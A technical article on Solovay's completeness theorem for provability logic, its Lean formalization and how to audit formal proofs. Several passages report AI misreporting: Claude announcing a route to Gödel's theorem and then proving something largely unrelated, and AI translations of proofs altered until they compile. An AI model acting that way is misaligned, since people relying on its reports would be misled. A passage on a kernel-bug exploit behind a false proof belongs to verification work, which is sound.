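A formalizer who wants only the bisimulation can use a simpler relation, in which N is accessible from M if N satisfies every sentence σ for which Prov(⌜σ⌝) is true in M. If Prov(⌜σ⌝) is false in M, then by D1 and D2 the sentences τ for which Prov(⌜τ⌝) is true in M do not imply σ. The ordinary completeness theorem, which is already in the Lean library, then gives an accessible model where σ is false. This works over IΣ₁ and needs no truth predicates, but it does not give Henk's more interesting result that M can define the models accessible from it.

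### Failed proof searches instead of countermodels

Solovay's construction needs a finite object that guarantees that GL does not prove A, such as a countermodel. Becker and Sierra Miranda instead use a failed search for a proof in the cut-free sequent calculus. They describe the search as a game between a verifier, who tries to show that a sequent is provable, and a refuter.

The positions of the game are sequents Γ ⇒ Δ. A player who has to move and cannot loses.

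- If a formula occurs on both sides, or ⊥ is on the left, the refuter is to move but has no moves. The verifier has won, because such a sequent is provable.
- Otherwise, if the sequent contains an implication that still needs breaking down, the refuter breaks it down. For B → C on the left, the refuter chooses between adding B on the right and adding C on the left. For B → C on the right, B goes to the left and C to the right.
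- When nothing is left to break down, the verifier picks a boxed formula □B on the right. The next position has B alone on the right. On its left are □B and, for every □C that was on the left before, both □C and C.

In the running example, the game follows the same steps as the search that produced the three-world model. If the verifier picks □p, the refuter puts q on the left, since choosing p would lose at once. No boxed formula remains on the right, so the verifier cannot move and the refuter wins. The case where the verifier picks □q is symmetrical.

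Becker and Sierra Miranda prove that the game always ends by attaching two numbers to each position. The first is the number of subformulas in the sequent, excluding boxed formulas already on the left. The second is the total length of the formulas that still need breaking down. Each move by the refuter lowers the second number without raising the first. Each move by the verifier lowers the first, because □B moves to the left, where it was not before. Since every play ends and each position has only finitely many moves, one of the players has a winning strategy by a classical theorem of Zermelo. The verifier has one exactly when the sequent is provable in the calculus.

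Thus, if GL does not prove A, the refuter has a winning strategy for ⇒ A. The plays that follow one fixed winning strategy and stop where the verifier is to move form a finite tree, in which each step is one move by the verifier and the refuter's replies. In the example, the tree has three nodes, arranged like the three worlds. The nodes are whole plays rather than just positions, so every node except the first has exactly one immediate predecessor.

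Becker and Sierra Miranda add a node 0 below this tree and build the Solovay sentences without the function h, as in the previous section. The realization f(p) is the disjunction of the Sᵢ for the nodes i whose sequent has p on the left. A new truth lemma takes the place of truth at a world:

- if B is on the left at node i, then T ⊢ Sᵢ → f(B);
- if B is on the right at node i, then T ⊢ Sᵢ → ¬f(B).

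The proof by induction uses two facts about boxed formulas. If □B is on the left at a node, then B is on the left at all later nodes. If □B is on the right, then B is on the right at some immediate successor. L2 is therefore needed only for immediate successors, where it holds by definition, so the proof doesn't need the argument with D3 for more distant worlds.

For GL, the savings in Lean would be modest. The formalizer could skip truth at worlds, completeness for rooted models and unraveling, but Saitou and Noguchi already have all of these, and they build their countermodels from the unprovable sequents of the same calculus. The formalizer could also leave the game out of the code by defining a refutation as a finite tree of sequents and proving by induction on the two numbers that every sequent has a proof or a refutation.

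### Two provability predicates and the logic ER

The method pays off for logics that have a good sequent calculus but no good models. ER is a logic with two boxes, □₀ for provability in a theory T₀ and □₁ for provability in a stronger theory T₁ that proves Prov_T₀(⌜σ⌝) → σ for every sentence σ. Examples are IΣ₁ with PA, and PA with the set theory ZF. Both boxes obey the laws of GL. In addition, □ᵢA implies □ⱼ□ᵢA for either choice of i and j, and there is one characteristic axiom:

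□₁(□₀A → A)

A Kripke frame for ER would have one accessibility relation for each box. For the characteristic axiom to hold under every assignment of truth values, each world accessible through the relation for □₁ must be accessible from itself through the relation for □₀. Löb's axiom for □₀ rules out such worlds, so no world is accessible through the relation for □₁, and □₁⊥ is true everywhere. But ER does not prove □₁⊥, since that would mean that T₀ proves T₁ inconsistent. So no class of Kripke frames characterizes ER.

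Earlier proofs of arithmetical completeness for ER worked around this. Carlson used models of a weaker logic that satisfy enough instances of the characteristic axiom. Visser added a topology to the models, which made them infinite.

In the sequent calculus, every sequent carries a label, 0 or 1. When the verifier picks a formula □ᵢB, the next sequent has label i. The characteristic axiom becomes one more rule, which says that in a sequent with label 1 that has □₀C on the left, the refuter must also add C on the left. The game is still finite, and the refuter's strategy is again a finite tree. In the arithmetical construction, moving to a node with label i now requires a proof in Tᵢ.

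The truth lemma needs two changes, both for boxed formulas on the left:

1. Let □₀B be on the left at a node i with label 1. In the proof for GL, Sᵢ implies that Sᵢ is refutable, so only the later nodes matter. Here Sᵢ implies only that T₁ refutes Sᵢ, and T₀ may not. But the new rule has put B on the left at i itself, so Sᵢ implies f(B) too.
2. Let □₁B be on the left. At later nodes with label 0, B need not be on the left. However, T₁ refutes the Solovay sentence Sⱼ of every such node j. The sentence implies that T₀ refutes it, and T₁ proves that whatever T₀ refutes is false. These nodes therefore make no difference to what T₁ proves.

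The Lean code could accommodate much of this because its definition of a provability predicate already separates the base theory from the theory whose proofs the predicate describes. The example with IΣ₁ and PA would also require a Lean proof that PA proves Prov_IΣ₁(⌜σ⌝) → σ for every σ. The standard proof of this uses partial truth definitions, which Saitou and Noguchi have not yet finished formalizing.

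### What each proof requires

| | Classical proof | Pakhomov | Henk | Becker and Sierra Miranda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed points | for the sentences | only for auxiliary theorems | for the sentences | for the sentences |
| Modal semantics | finite rooted models | finite trees | finite models and bisimulation | none |
| Sequent calculus | optional | optional | optional | required |
| Model theory of PA | none | inconsistencies and omitted types, inside ACA₀ | definable models with truth predicates | none |
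| Weakest theory covered | elementary arithmetic | PA | IΣ₂ | elementary arithmetic |

None of the three alternative proofs has a known formalization. When Saitou and Noguchi published in September 2026, they knew of no earlier formalization of any arithmetical completeness theorem. Their own formalization uses Solovay sentences to embed finite models.

The function-free construction is still the best choice for someone who is starting from nothing and wants only the theorem about GL. Its input can be either countermodels or refutation trees, and refutation trees are better if ER is to follow. Pakhomov's proof would be a much larger project. It would be worth formalizing for the Injecting Inconsistencies Theorem or as an independent check of Solovay's idea, but not as a shortcut.

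## What the Lean formalization proves and what it leaves out

Saitou and Noguchi's proof of Solovay's theorem is part of Formalized Formal Logic, their Lean project for mathematical logic. Saitou is in charge of the arithmetic, Noguchi of the modal logic, and they share the provability logic. Their proofs of both incompleteness theorems were complete, with no steps left unproved, on 4 September 2024, and the proof of Solovay's theorem followed on 6 April 2025. They identify the commit that completed each proof, so anyone can check these dates. Their written account came out in September 2026.

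The provability logic code has since moved. In July 2026 it was in a separate package, FormalizedFormalLogic's *ProvabilityLogic*, but by November the project's main repository, *Foundation*, listed the same results. Saitou and Noguchi fixed the versions labelled v1 so that readers can compare the code with the paper.

### Other formalizations

Saitou and Noguchi know of no earlier formalization of the arithmetical side of provability logic, and of none that proves the incompleteness theorems entirely within arithmetic. FormalizedFormalLogic's list *awesome logic formalization*, which covers many proof assistants, mentions Solovay's theorem only in the project's own entry. The list comes from the same people as the claim, but the closest work in other systems does not include the theorem either. *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light* and Bilotta's later HOLMS project, also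 in HOL Light, cover only modal logic. Popescu and Traytel formalized the incompleteness theorems in Isabelle, and Bailitis formalized Löb's theorem in Rocq.

The closest work by an AI concerns the second incompleteness theorem. *Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (Coquand, 2026) describes how Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, formalized the theorem in Agda for a small theory of primitive recursive functions. Claude wrote all of the roughly 50,000 lines, following lecture notes from 1963. An earlier attempt, in which Claude worked on its own for several days, went wrong because it was based on a paper that contains a false theorem. Claude could not prove this theorem and announced another route to Gödel's result, but what it then proved had very little to do with that result.

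As of December 2026, no second formalization of Solovay's theorem is known, by people or by AI.

### What the theorems cover

The main results concern a theory T in the language of arithmetic that extends IΣ₁ and has a Δ₁ definition of its axioms. Some need a further condition:

| Result proved in Lean | Further condition on T |
|---|---|
| PL_T(T) = GL + □^hgt(T)⊥ | none |
| PL_T(T) = GL (Solovay's first theorem) | Σ₁-sound, for example PA |
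| PL_T(TA) = S (Solovay's second theorem) | all theorems of T are true |
| Grz is the logic of "provable and true" in T | height ω |
| Classification of the logics PL_T(U) | none |
| Classification of the logics PL_T(TA) | none |

The formalized theorem doesn't cover set theories such as ZF, because they have a different language, although Solovay's theorem also holds for them. Saitou and Noguchi hope to transfer the incompleteness theorems to set theory by formalizing an interpretation of PA in ZF, which would avoid repeating the coding in set theory.

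The formalization only partly covers theories whose axioms a program can list but not decide. Craig's trick replaces such a theory with an equivalent one whose axioms are decidable, and the formalization proves that the original theory cannot prove the consistency of the replacement. To conclude that the original theory cannot prove its own consistency, Saitou and Noguchi would also have to carry out Craig's trick inside arithmetic and show there that the two theories prove the same sentences, which they have not done.

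The library also contains many related results. One is the Friedman–Goldfarb–Harrington theorem: if we assume Con(T), every Σ₁ sentence is equivalent to a sentence of the form □π. Another concerns the algebra of sentences in which two sentences count as equal when T proves them equivalent. These algebras are isomorphic for all consistent theories in scope, including IΣ₁ and PA. If □ is added as an operation, the algebras for PA and ZF are known not to be isomorphic, but this has not yet been formalized in Lean.

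### Grz, the logic of "provable and true"

Gödel's logic S4 contains □p → p, which is not a law for provability in PA. It becomes one if □A means "A is provable and true", that is, if a realization translates □A as f(A) ∧ Prov(⌜f(A)⌝). Goldblatt and Boolos showed that the logic of this combined notion is Grz, named after Grzegorczyk. It replaces Löb's axiom in GL by two others:

- □A → A;
- □(□(A → □A) → A) → A.

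We can translate Grz into GL by replacing every □B with B ∧ □B, which we write ⊡B. Then Grz proves A exactly when GL proves the translation of A. The translation of □p → p is the tautology (p ∧ □p) → p. The translation of the other axiom, with p for A, is

⊡(⊡(p → ⊡p) → p) → p

Suppose this formula is false at a world w of a finite GL-model. Then p is false at w, and ⊡(p → ⊡p) → p is true at w and at every world accessible from w. So ⊡(p → ⊡p) is false at w. Since p → ⊡p is true at w, it must be false at some accessible world v. Then p is true at v but false at some world u accessible from v. So u is in the same situation as w, and we can repeat the argument forever, which is impossible in a finite GL-model.

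Completeness for Grz therefore reduces to completeness for GL. The Lean formalization proves it for every T of height ω, which includes some theories that are not Σ₁-sound. If all theorems of T are true, Grz is the logic of the true principles about "provable and true" as well as the provable ones. Ordinary provability differs in this respect, because its provable principles form GL and its true ones form the larger logic S.

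Saitou and Noguchi also formalized a completeness theorem for restricted realizations, in which f(p) must be built from Con(PA) using □ and the propositional connectives. Under this restriction, □(□p → q) ∨ □(□q → p) is a law for PA, although it is false at world 1 of the three-world countermodel for □(p ∨ q) → (□p ∨ □q). Worlds 2 and 3 of that model both have rank 0, so each sentence of this restricted kind has the same truth value at both. Adding the formula to GL as an axiom gives the logic GL.3, which is exactly the logic of these realizations.

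### The trace of a formula

The classification theorem answers a broader question than Solovay's: which modal logics have the form PL_T(U) at all? Artemov, Visser, Japaridze and others worked on it, and Beklemishev completed the answer. It depends on the heights of countermodels. The trace of a formula A is the set of numbers n such that A is false at the root of some finite GL-model of height n. For example:

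| Formula | Trace |
|---|---|
| □p → □□p | empty |
| ¬□⊥ | 0 |
| □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥ | n |
| □(p ∨ q) → (□p ∨ □q) | 1, 2, 3, … |
| □p → p | 0, 1, 2, … |

Let Fₙ be the formula □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥, which is false exactly at worlds of rank n, so F₀ is ¬□⊥. The trace of a logic is the union of the traces of its formulas. The trace of a provability logic largely determines the logic.

The first is that if A is a law and n is in its trace, then Fₙ is also a law. Because n is in the trace, A is false at the root of some model of height n. Among the Solovay sentences constructed for this model, the root's sentence S₁ implies ¬f(A), so U proves ¬S₁. The root is the only world of rank n, so S₁ is equivalent to □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ ∧ ¬□ⁿ⊥, whose negation is Fₙ.

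The other reason is that the trace of a single formula is either finite or contains all numbers from some point on. Suppose A has k boxed parts and is false at the root of a model of height n > k. A longest chain from the root has n steps. Along this chain, a boxed part of A can change from false to true but never back, so at least one step, say from x to y, changes none of them. We can then insert a copy of y between x and y without affecting the truth of any part of A. So A also fails at height n + 1 and, by repetition, at every greater height.

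This settles the case in which infinitely many numbers are missing from the trace of PL_T(U). Every law A then has a finite trace. If Fₙ is true at a root for every n in A's trace, the root's rank is not in that trace, so A is true at the root. By completeness for finite models, GL proves A from these Fₙ. PL_T(U) is therefore GL plus the formulas Fₙ for all n in the trace of PL_T(U).

### The logics A, D and S

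If the trace contains all numbers, more than one logic is possible. Each of these three contains the one before it:

- A is GL plus Fₙ for every n, or equivalently GL plus ¬□ⁿ⊥ for every n.
- D is GL plus ¬□⊥ and □(□A ∨ □B) → (□A ∨ □B).
- S is GL plus □A → A.

The classification theorem implies that a provability logic with this trace is A, D, S or the set of all formulas. Most of the difficulty is in showing that no provability logic lies strictly between A and D or strictly between D and S. One of these facts needs an argument about arithmetic, and the other needs an argument about Kripke models.

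In the remaining case, only finitely many numbers are missing from the trace. Let M be GL plus the negation of the conjunction of Fₙ for all missing n. This negation is true at a root exactly when the root's rank is one of the missing numbers. If PL_T(U) is not contained in S, then PL_T(U) equals M. Otherwise, PL_T(U) is D ∩ M, S ∩ M, or GL plus Fₙ for all n in the trace.

With PA for T, different choices of U give the following logics:

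| Theory U | PL_PA(U) | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| PA | GL | empty |
| PA + Con(PA) | GL + ¬□⊥ | 0 |
| PA + ¬Con(PA) | GL + □⊥ | 1, 2, 3, … |
| PA + ¬□ⁿ⊥ for every n | A | all numbers |
| PA + □σ → σ for every Σ₁ sentence σ | D | all numbers |
| true arithmetic | S | all numbers |

Intersections such as S ∩ M also occur. If U consists of all true sentences that PA + ¬Con(PA) proves, then PL_PA(U) is the intersection of S and GL + □⊥.

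U must at least prove the laws of GL, as every extension of IΣ₁ does, because every logic on the list contains GL. Saitou and Noguchi's description of U as an arbitrary arithmetical theory therefore cannot be meant literally. The exact hypothesis is in the code.

The library also contains Beklemishev's classification of the logics PL_T(TA), which consist of the true principles. If T has height ω, the logic is S, D or A, depending on how sound T is. If T has finite height n, the logic is GL plus □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ and ¬□ⁿ⊥.

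### The two remaining gaps

Saitou and Noguchi report two theorems of provability logic whose proofs still contain a `sorry`. Neither Solovay's theorems nor the classification depends on them.

One is the row for D in the table above, which they state for every Σ₁-sound T in place of PA. D does appear in the sorry-free part of the library, as PL_T(TA) for some theories T, so the gap concerns only this particular pair of theories. The case of PA shows where the difficulty is. Let U be PA plus □σ → σ for every Σ₁ sentence σ. Since ¬□⊥ is □⊥ → ⊥, and □A ∨ □B always translates into a Σ₁ sentence, U proves all instances of D's axioms. By the classification, PL_PA(U) is then D, S or the set of all formulas. U is consistent, which excludes the set of all formulas. S is excluded by the following argument:

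1. Let π be the sentence "every Σ₁ sentence that PA proves is true". It is true, and PA + π proves all the axioms of U.
2. If PL_PA(U) were S, then U would prove □σ → σ for every sentence σ. In particular, PA + π would prove □¬π → ¬π, and therefore ¬□¬π.
3. But ¬□¬π expresses the consistency of PA + π. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA + π cannot prove it.

Writing down π requires a partial truth definition, an arithmetical formula that defines truth only for Σ₁ sentences. Such a formula exists, but the Lean library does not have one yet. The library also lacks the tools of this kind needed to formalize other well-known results, such as Ryll-Nardzewski's theorem that no finite list of axioms is equivalent to PA.

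The other gap is the uniform version of Solovay's theorem, which uses one realization for all formulas. Saitou and Noguchi give no reason for omitting it, but the usual proof suggests that the obstacle is more coding. That proof places countermodels for all the non-theorems of GL side by side above a single world 0, which makes the model infinite. As a result, f(p) can no longer be a finite disjunction of Solovay sentences and must be a single formula expressing that the function h settles at a world where p is true. The formalizer must also code the whole infinite list of countermodels inside arithmetic so that h can be traced through it in IΣ₁, whereas the worlds of a single finite model can be named one by one from outside arithmetic. None of this requires partial truth definitions, so the uniform version could probably be finished first.

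### The part played by AI

Saitou and Noguchi wrote the original proofs of the three main theorems without any AI-generated code. They later used Claude for parts of the modal and provability logic. For each main theorem in those parts, they chose the strategy and wrote the formal statement, then left the proof to Claude, often with a hint such as which induction to use. Many proofs in this area are inductions over formulas or over the rules of a calculus. On paper, one works out a few representative cases and omits the rest, but Lean requires all of them, and Saitou and Noguchi saw little value in a person writing them out.

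Most of the classification theorem and a general reorganization of the provability logic code took about three weeks this way. Because the reorganization covered the package containing Solovay's theorem, the current proof may include code by Claude. The latest version certain to have been written by people alone dates from April 2025.

Saitou and Noguchi also let an AI model formalize a harder result with less guidance, namely that PA cannot prove that every Goodstein sequence ends. These are sequences of numbers that grow enormously before they fall to 0. The code has no `sorry` and adds no axioms, but Saitou and Noguchi do not count it among their results because they have not finished checking its definitions and statements.

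AI systems have since formalized much larger proofs. In August 2026, a team at Anthropic had Claude formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which took eleven days. People wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem in Lean, though Claude could build on existing libraries. An independent AI formalization of Solovay's theorem therefore looks feasible, but its statement would be harder to supply because it depends on definitions of formulas, proofs, PA and the provability predicate, whereas Fermat's theorem mentions only numbers, addition and powers.

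## Checking that a finished formalization proves the right theorem

Suppose Lean accepts a proof of `@LogicGL α = (PA.provabilityLogic)`. An auditor still has to check that the proof has no gaps, which a computer can do almost entirely, and that the line states Solovay's theorem, which requires a person to read the definitions. The second check matters more for this theorem. Logicians have known prose proofs for fifty years, so the theorem is hardly in doubt, but the line depends on definitions ranging from the syntax of arithmetic to the coding of proofs.

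### What the kernel guarantees

If the kernel accepts a theorem, then the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and its imports. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains how far this goes. The post appeared in November, a month after OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. It sets out four questions to ask about any such code:

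1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the permitted axioms?
4. Does a second kernel agree?

The first question is not a formality. For about 38 of the OpenAI papers, the accompanying Lean code does not even state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. The post also gives a small example of a wrong statement, which looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

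```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In Lean, ℕ includes 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Anyone who tried to prove the statement would soon discover this mistake. A mistake that makes a statement *easier* to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which is that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. The misleading version replaces the equation with a condition on a difference. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 work for every even number from 6 on. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the statement is true even though it isn't Goldbach's conjecture.

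Lean's kernel also doesn't check that the code follows the prose proof it is supposed to formalize. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a proof into Lean can change its content until it compiles, and they show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written one. Any proof will do for someone who only relies on Solovay's theorem, but someone who wants to cite the Lean code as a check of Solovay's own argument needs the two to match. The code probably builds its sentences without the function h, in which case it doesn't check his argument.

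### Axioms, a rebuild and a second checker

One command looks for gaps and hidden assumptions:

```
#print axioms LogicGL.eq_provabilityLogic_peano_arithmetic
```

It lists every axiom of Lean that the theorem uses, directly or through other theorems. Three are standard, as Lean's *Axioms* explains:

- `propext`: equivalent propositions are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any nonempty type.
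- `Quot.sound`: when a type is divided up by a relation, related elements become equal.

A `sorry` appears in the list as `sorryAx`, an axiom that proves anything. A name containing `_native` means that compiled code did some calculation, so the proof relies on the compiler as well as the kernel. Any other name is an axiom that somebody added.

The command is more reliable than searching the source for "sorry". Saitou and Noguchi's library still has gaps in two theorems that Solovay's theorem does not use. A text search would find those irrelevant gaps, and it could miss one in an imported library. The editor's blue check marks beside a finished theorem are not enough either, because they appear even if an earlier theorem it depends on has a gap.

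The axioms listed by `#print axioms` belong to Lean, not to PA. The Lean code represents PA as a set of formulas, so PA's induction axioms never appear in the list. `Classical.choice` appears because the reasoning about PA uses an axiom of choice, which does not add one to PA itself.

The list of axioms can also change even if the proof does not. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a one-line theorem that depends on two axioms under Lean 4.35.0 and on all three under 4.36.0, because the newer release finds a different proof of a routine library fact. The site also used the Xena Project's questions to check 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of them, but two files no longer compiled under the current Lean, and thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files prove. An auditor should therefore record the Lean version with the list of axioms.

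The next step is to rebuild the project from source, here from the versions labelled v1. Building a Lean project runs the project's own code, which could in principle delete files, so a sandbox is wise when the authors are unknown. Very large projects also need large machines. The Xena Project's author ran out of memory building Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and had to borrow a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

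After the build, a tool called `lean4checker` can run the stored proofs through the kernel again. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, this catches theorems that a metaprogram slipped in without a check. (A metaprogram is Lean code that produces other Lean code. Tactics are the everyday example.)

A second checker guards against mistakes in the kernel. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), this has recently become much easier. Since version 4.35.0, the command `lake check --paranoid` runs a project through the official kernel and four others. Two of them, nanoda and lean4lean, come from independent developers. The third, con-leche, is the first Lean kernel that is both written in Lean and proved consistent, meaning that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under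 close supervision. The fourth, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into Rust, which protects against bugs in Lean's compiler.

The consistency proof for con-leche assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, by the second incompleteness theorem, Lean's logic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency.

The strictest check uses a tool called `comparator`. The auditor writes a file that contains the statement with a `sorry` for its proof, and `comparator` tests whether the submitted code proves exactly this statement, with the same definitions, including any that those definitions depend on. For Solovay's theorem, the auditor must also write all these definitions independently or import them from the project. Importing them is reasonable only after reading them, because `comparator` does not check whether they are the right definitions.

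### The kernel bug of July 2026

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a bug that let Lean's kernel accept a proof of a contradiction. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. It contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The Lean developers had a fix an hour later.

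The bug was in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types. An inductive type, such as the type of modal formulas, is defined by rules for building its elements. It is nested if the rules use the new type inside another one, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of trees. The kernel then generates an auxiliary type to replace "list of trees". Some types have parameters that none of their building rules mention. The auxiliary type omitted these parameters, so the kernel never checked them. An attacker could use a nonsensical expression as such a parameter and derive a contradiction from it.

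Ordinary Lean code cannot trigger the bug because Lean's front end, which translates what a user writes into the kernel's language, checks the parameters and rejects the invalid definition. The attack requires a metaprogram that sends the definition directly to the kernel.

Kumar's file had also passed nanoda, which checked the spot that the kernel skipped but had an unrelated bug. The file contained an expression that exploited both bugs. nanoda's developer had fixed its bug a week earlier. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), the release note for the kernel fix, warns that `comparator` was vulnerable too. The checker lean4lean had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had ported that part of the kernel's code.

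Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, used the incident to question the idea of second checkers. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and here the second checker failed as well. Two days later, de Moura's postmortem gave some evidence in favor of second checkers. After the incident, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI specialized in security and found several more bugs, all of which nanoda caught. Selsam was deliberately looking for bugs, so Paulson's remark about real incidents may still stand. But a false proof now has to exploit different bugs in several programs at once, which is much harder than exploiting a bug in one.

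The postmortem does not discuss individual projects, but the bug almost certainly does not affect the proof of Solovay's theorem. Nobody sends a malformed definition past the front end by accident, and Saitou and Noguchi, who wrote the April 2025 proof themselves, had no reason to attack the kernel. The code that Claude contributed later needs slightly more care, because the Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, and Kumar's file shows why. Running the current kernels on the project would remove the remaining doubt, but `lake check` needs Lean 4.35.0 or later, so an older version of the project may have to be updated first.

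Even if all kernels agree, one still has to trust Lean's logic and the tool that passes the proof to the kernels, and to assume that no single bug affects every kernel. For a theorem with several published proofs, these risks are small, and misreading a definition is a larger risk.

### Correct proofs about the wrong predicate

The library's general theorems about provability hold for every formula that satisfies D1 to D3, including some that have nothing to do with proofs.

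One of these predicates is x = x, for which □⊥ is a law. The general theorems show that a consistent T does not prove ¬□⊥, which is a "second incompleteness theorem" for this predicate. The theorem is correct and a kernel will accept it, but it holds only because T *refutes* ¬□⊥. The provability logic of this predicate is GL + □⊥, which is also that of PA + ¬Con(PA).

Saitou and Noguchi have a condition that excludes x = x as a provability predicate. They call it Kreisel's condition, and it requires that if T proves □σ, then T proves σ. When □ is defined by x = x, T proves □⊥ but not ⊥.

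Rosser's predicate, which ignores a proof of σ if a smaller number codes a proof of ¬σ, fails in the opposite way. It picks out the right sentences when T is consistent, yet T proves its own consistency in this form:

1. Suppose T refutes some sentence σ, and let d be the code of a proof of ¬σ.
2. Since T is consistent, none of the numbers up to d codes a proof of σ. This is a finite calculation, so even the base theory can carry it out.
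3. So the base theory knows that any proof of σ would have a code larger than d, and that such a proof does not count. It therefore proves ¬□σ.
4. T refutes ⊥. Taking ⊥ for σ, the base theory proves ¬□⊥.

Saitou and Noguchi prove this in Lean too, under the name `kreisel_remark`. The meaning of a Lean theorem of the form `T ⊢ B.con`, with `con` for consistency, depends on what `B` is. A reader who saw only the theorem might think it refuted Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

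A proof of Solovay's equation rules out some such mistakes, but it does not show that the box means provability in PA. With x = x or Rosser's predicate, the set of laws would not be GL, so the equation could not be proved. But if the coded axioms of PA included Con(PA) by mistake, the box would stand for provability in PA + Con(PA), and the laws that PA proves would still be exactly GL. PA proves all theorems of GL for this box. Conversely, PA + Con(PA) proves everything that PA proves about the box, and its own provability logic is GL because it is Σ₁-sound, so PA proves no laws beyond GL.

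### Feferman's point about the axioms

The logician Solomon Feferman showed in 1960 that a predicate can mislead even if it treats proofs in the ordinary way. It is enough to describe the axioms in an unusual way. Let x count as an axiom if

- x is the code of an axiom of PA, and
- the axioms of PA with codes up to x are consistent.

PA is consistent, so the extra condition is always met, and the description picks out exactly the axioms of PA. PA can also confirm this for each particular axiom, because it proves that any given finite set of its axioms is consistent. A proof is a list of steps from these axioms, as usual. But now PA proves that no contradiction follows from them:

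1. Suppose there were a proof of ⊥. It uses finitely many axioms. (If it uses none, logic alone would be contradictory, and PA can rule that out.)
2. Let x be the largest axiom used. The proof then uses only axioms of PA with codes up to x.
3. Since x counts as an axiom, those axioms are consistent, so they cannot yield ⊥.

The new predicate does not contradict the second incompleteness theorem, because it does not satisfy D3. The usual proof of D3 fails because "these axioms are consistent" is a claim about all possible proofs and is not a Σ₁ sentence. This example shows that "PA proves its own consistency" has no definite truth value until someone fixes a formula for "axiom of PA", even if we already know which sentences are axioms.

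In Lean, the condition `[T.Δ₁]` excludes Feferman's description, since it requires a Δ₁ formula, but it still allows descriptions like this one: x is an axiom if it is an axiom of PA, or if it is the sentence ⊥ ∧ ⊥ ∧ … ∧ ⊥ with n copies of ⊥, where n codes a proof of a contradiction in the set theory ZF. A program can check whether a given x satisfies this description. If ZF is consistent, the second clause never applies and the axioms are exactly those of PA, but PA cannot prove that the clause never applies. Under this description, the sentence that expresses the consistency of PA is equivalent in PA to Con(ZF), which is far stronger than the usual Con(PA). D1 to D3 and Solovay's theorem still hold.

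So `T.Δ₁` supplies the formula that goes into the provability predicate, rather than just recording a yes-or-no property of T, and Lean inserts that formula without showing it. Readers can ignore this if they only want to know that the logic is GL, but to use a particular sentence, such as Con(PA), they have to look at the formula that the code provides for PA.

The same issue explains why the Lean code treats the two incompleteness theorems differently when a program can list T's axioms but not decide them. The first theorem depends only on what T proves, so it carries over to T from the equivalent theory that Craig's trick provides. The second mentions a consistency sentence, and so it depends on the description of the axioms. In Lean it reads

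```
T ⊬ T.craig.consistent.val
```

`T.craig` is the version of `T` with new axioms, and the code cannot currently express provability from the original ones. A summary such as "the second incompleteness theorem for listable theories" omits this change of axioms, which is visible in the formal statement. The problem does not arise for PA, because PA already has a Δ₁ description.

### Definitions to read

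The reader can skip the proofs and every lemma. These are the definitions that the statement for PA depends on:

| In the Lean code | What to check |
|---|---|
| `LogicGL.ProofHilbert` | the axioms and both rules of GL |
| `Semiformula` and the relation `⊢` | formulas of arithmetic and what it means to prove one |
| `PeanoMinus`, `InductionScheme`, `Peano` | the basic axioms, and induction for every formula |
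| the instance `PA.Δ₁` | the formula that describes PA's axioms |
| `Proof`, `Provable`, `standardProvability` | the coded rules of proof, and "some number codes a proof" |
| `Realization`, `Formula.interpret` | □A becomes the predicate applied to the code of A's translation |
| `provabilityLogicRelativeTo` | "for every realization", with the two theories in the right roles |

The expression `U ⊢ f T A` in the last definition doesn't show a provability predicate, but Lean treats `f T A` as an abbreviation for the translation with T's standard predicate. This line uses both custom notation and automatically inserted instances, which the Lean Language Reference singles out as places where a statement can mean something unexpected.

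Some theorems in the library reduce how much a reader has to check. One proves that a formula is provable from the axioms of GL exactly when it is true in all finite GL-models, and a mistake in the axioms would have made this theorem unprovable. Likewise, the first-order completeness theorem shows that `⊢` matches truth in all models, which is easier to check than a list of proof rules.

Other formalizations can be harder to check. The Xena Project mentions a statement of the Hodge conjecture that rests on over 10,000 lines of new definitions, and a formal classification of the finite simple groups whose essential definitions take about 5,600 lines. No one is known to have checked those 5,600 lines carefully.

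### Theorems to demand

A good formalization also proves simple facts that would fail if a definition were wrong. For Solovay's theorem, an auditor should ask for at least these:

- **PA is an instance.** PA extends IΣ₁ and has a Δ₁ description of its axioms. Without this, a general theorem about "suitable theories" might not apply to PA at all.
- **PA is Σ₁-sound.** A mistyped axiom, for instance x · 0 = x, could make the formal "PA" inconsistent. A proof of Σ₁-soundness excludes that. It does not show that no axiom is missing, which is one more reason to read the list.
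- **The predicate is true of exactly the provable sentences.** In the natural numbers, Prov_T(⌜σ⌝) is true if and only if T proves σ. This would expose a stray axiom such as Con(PA).
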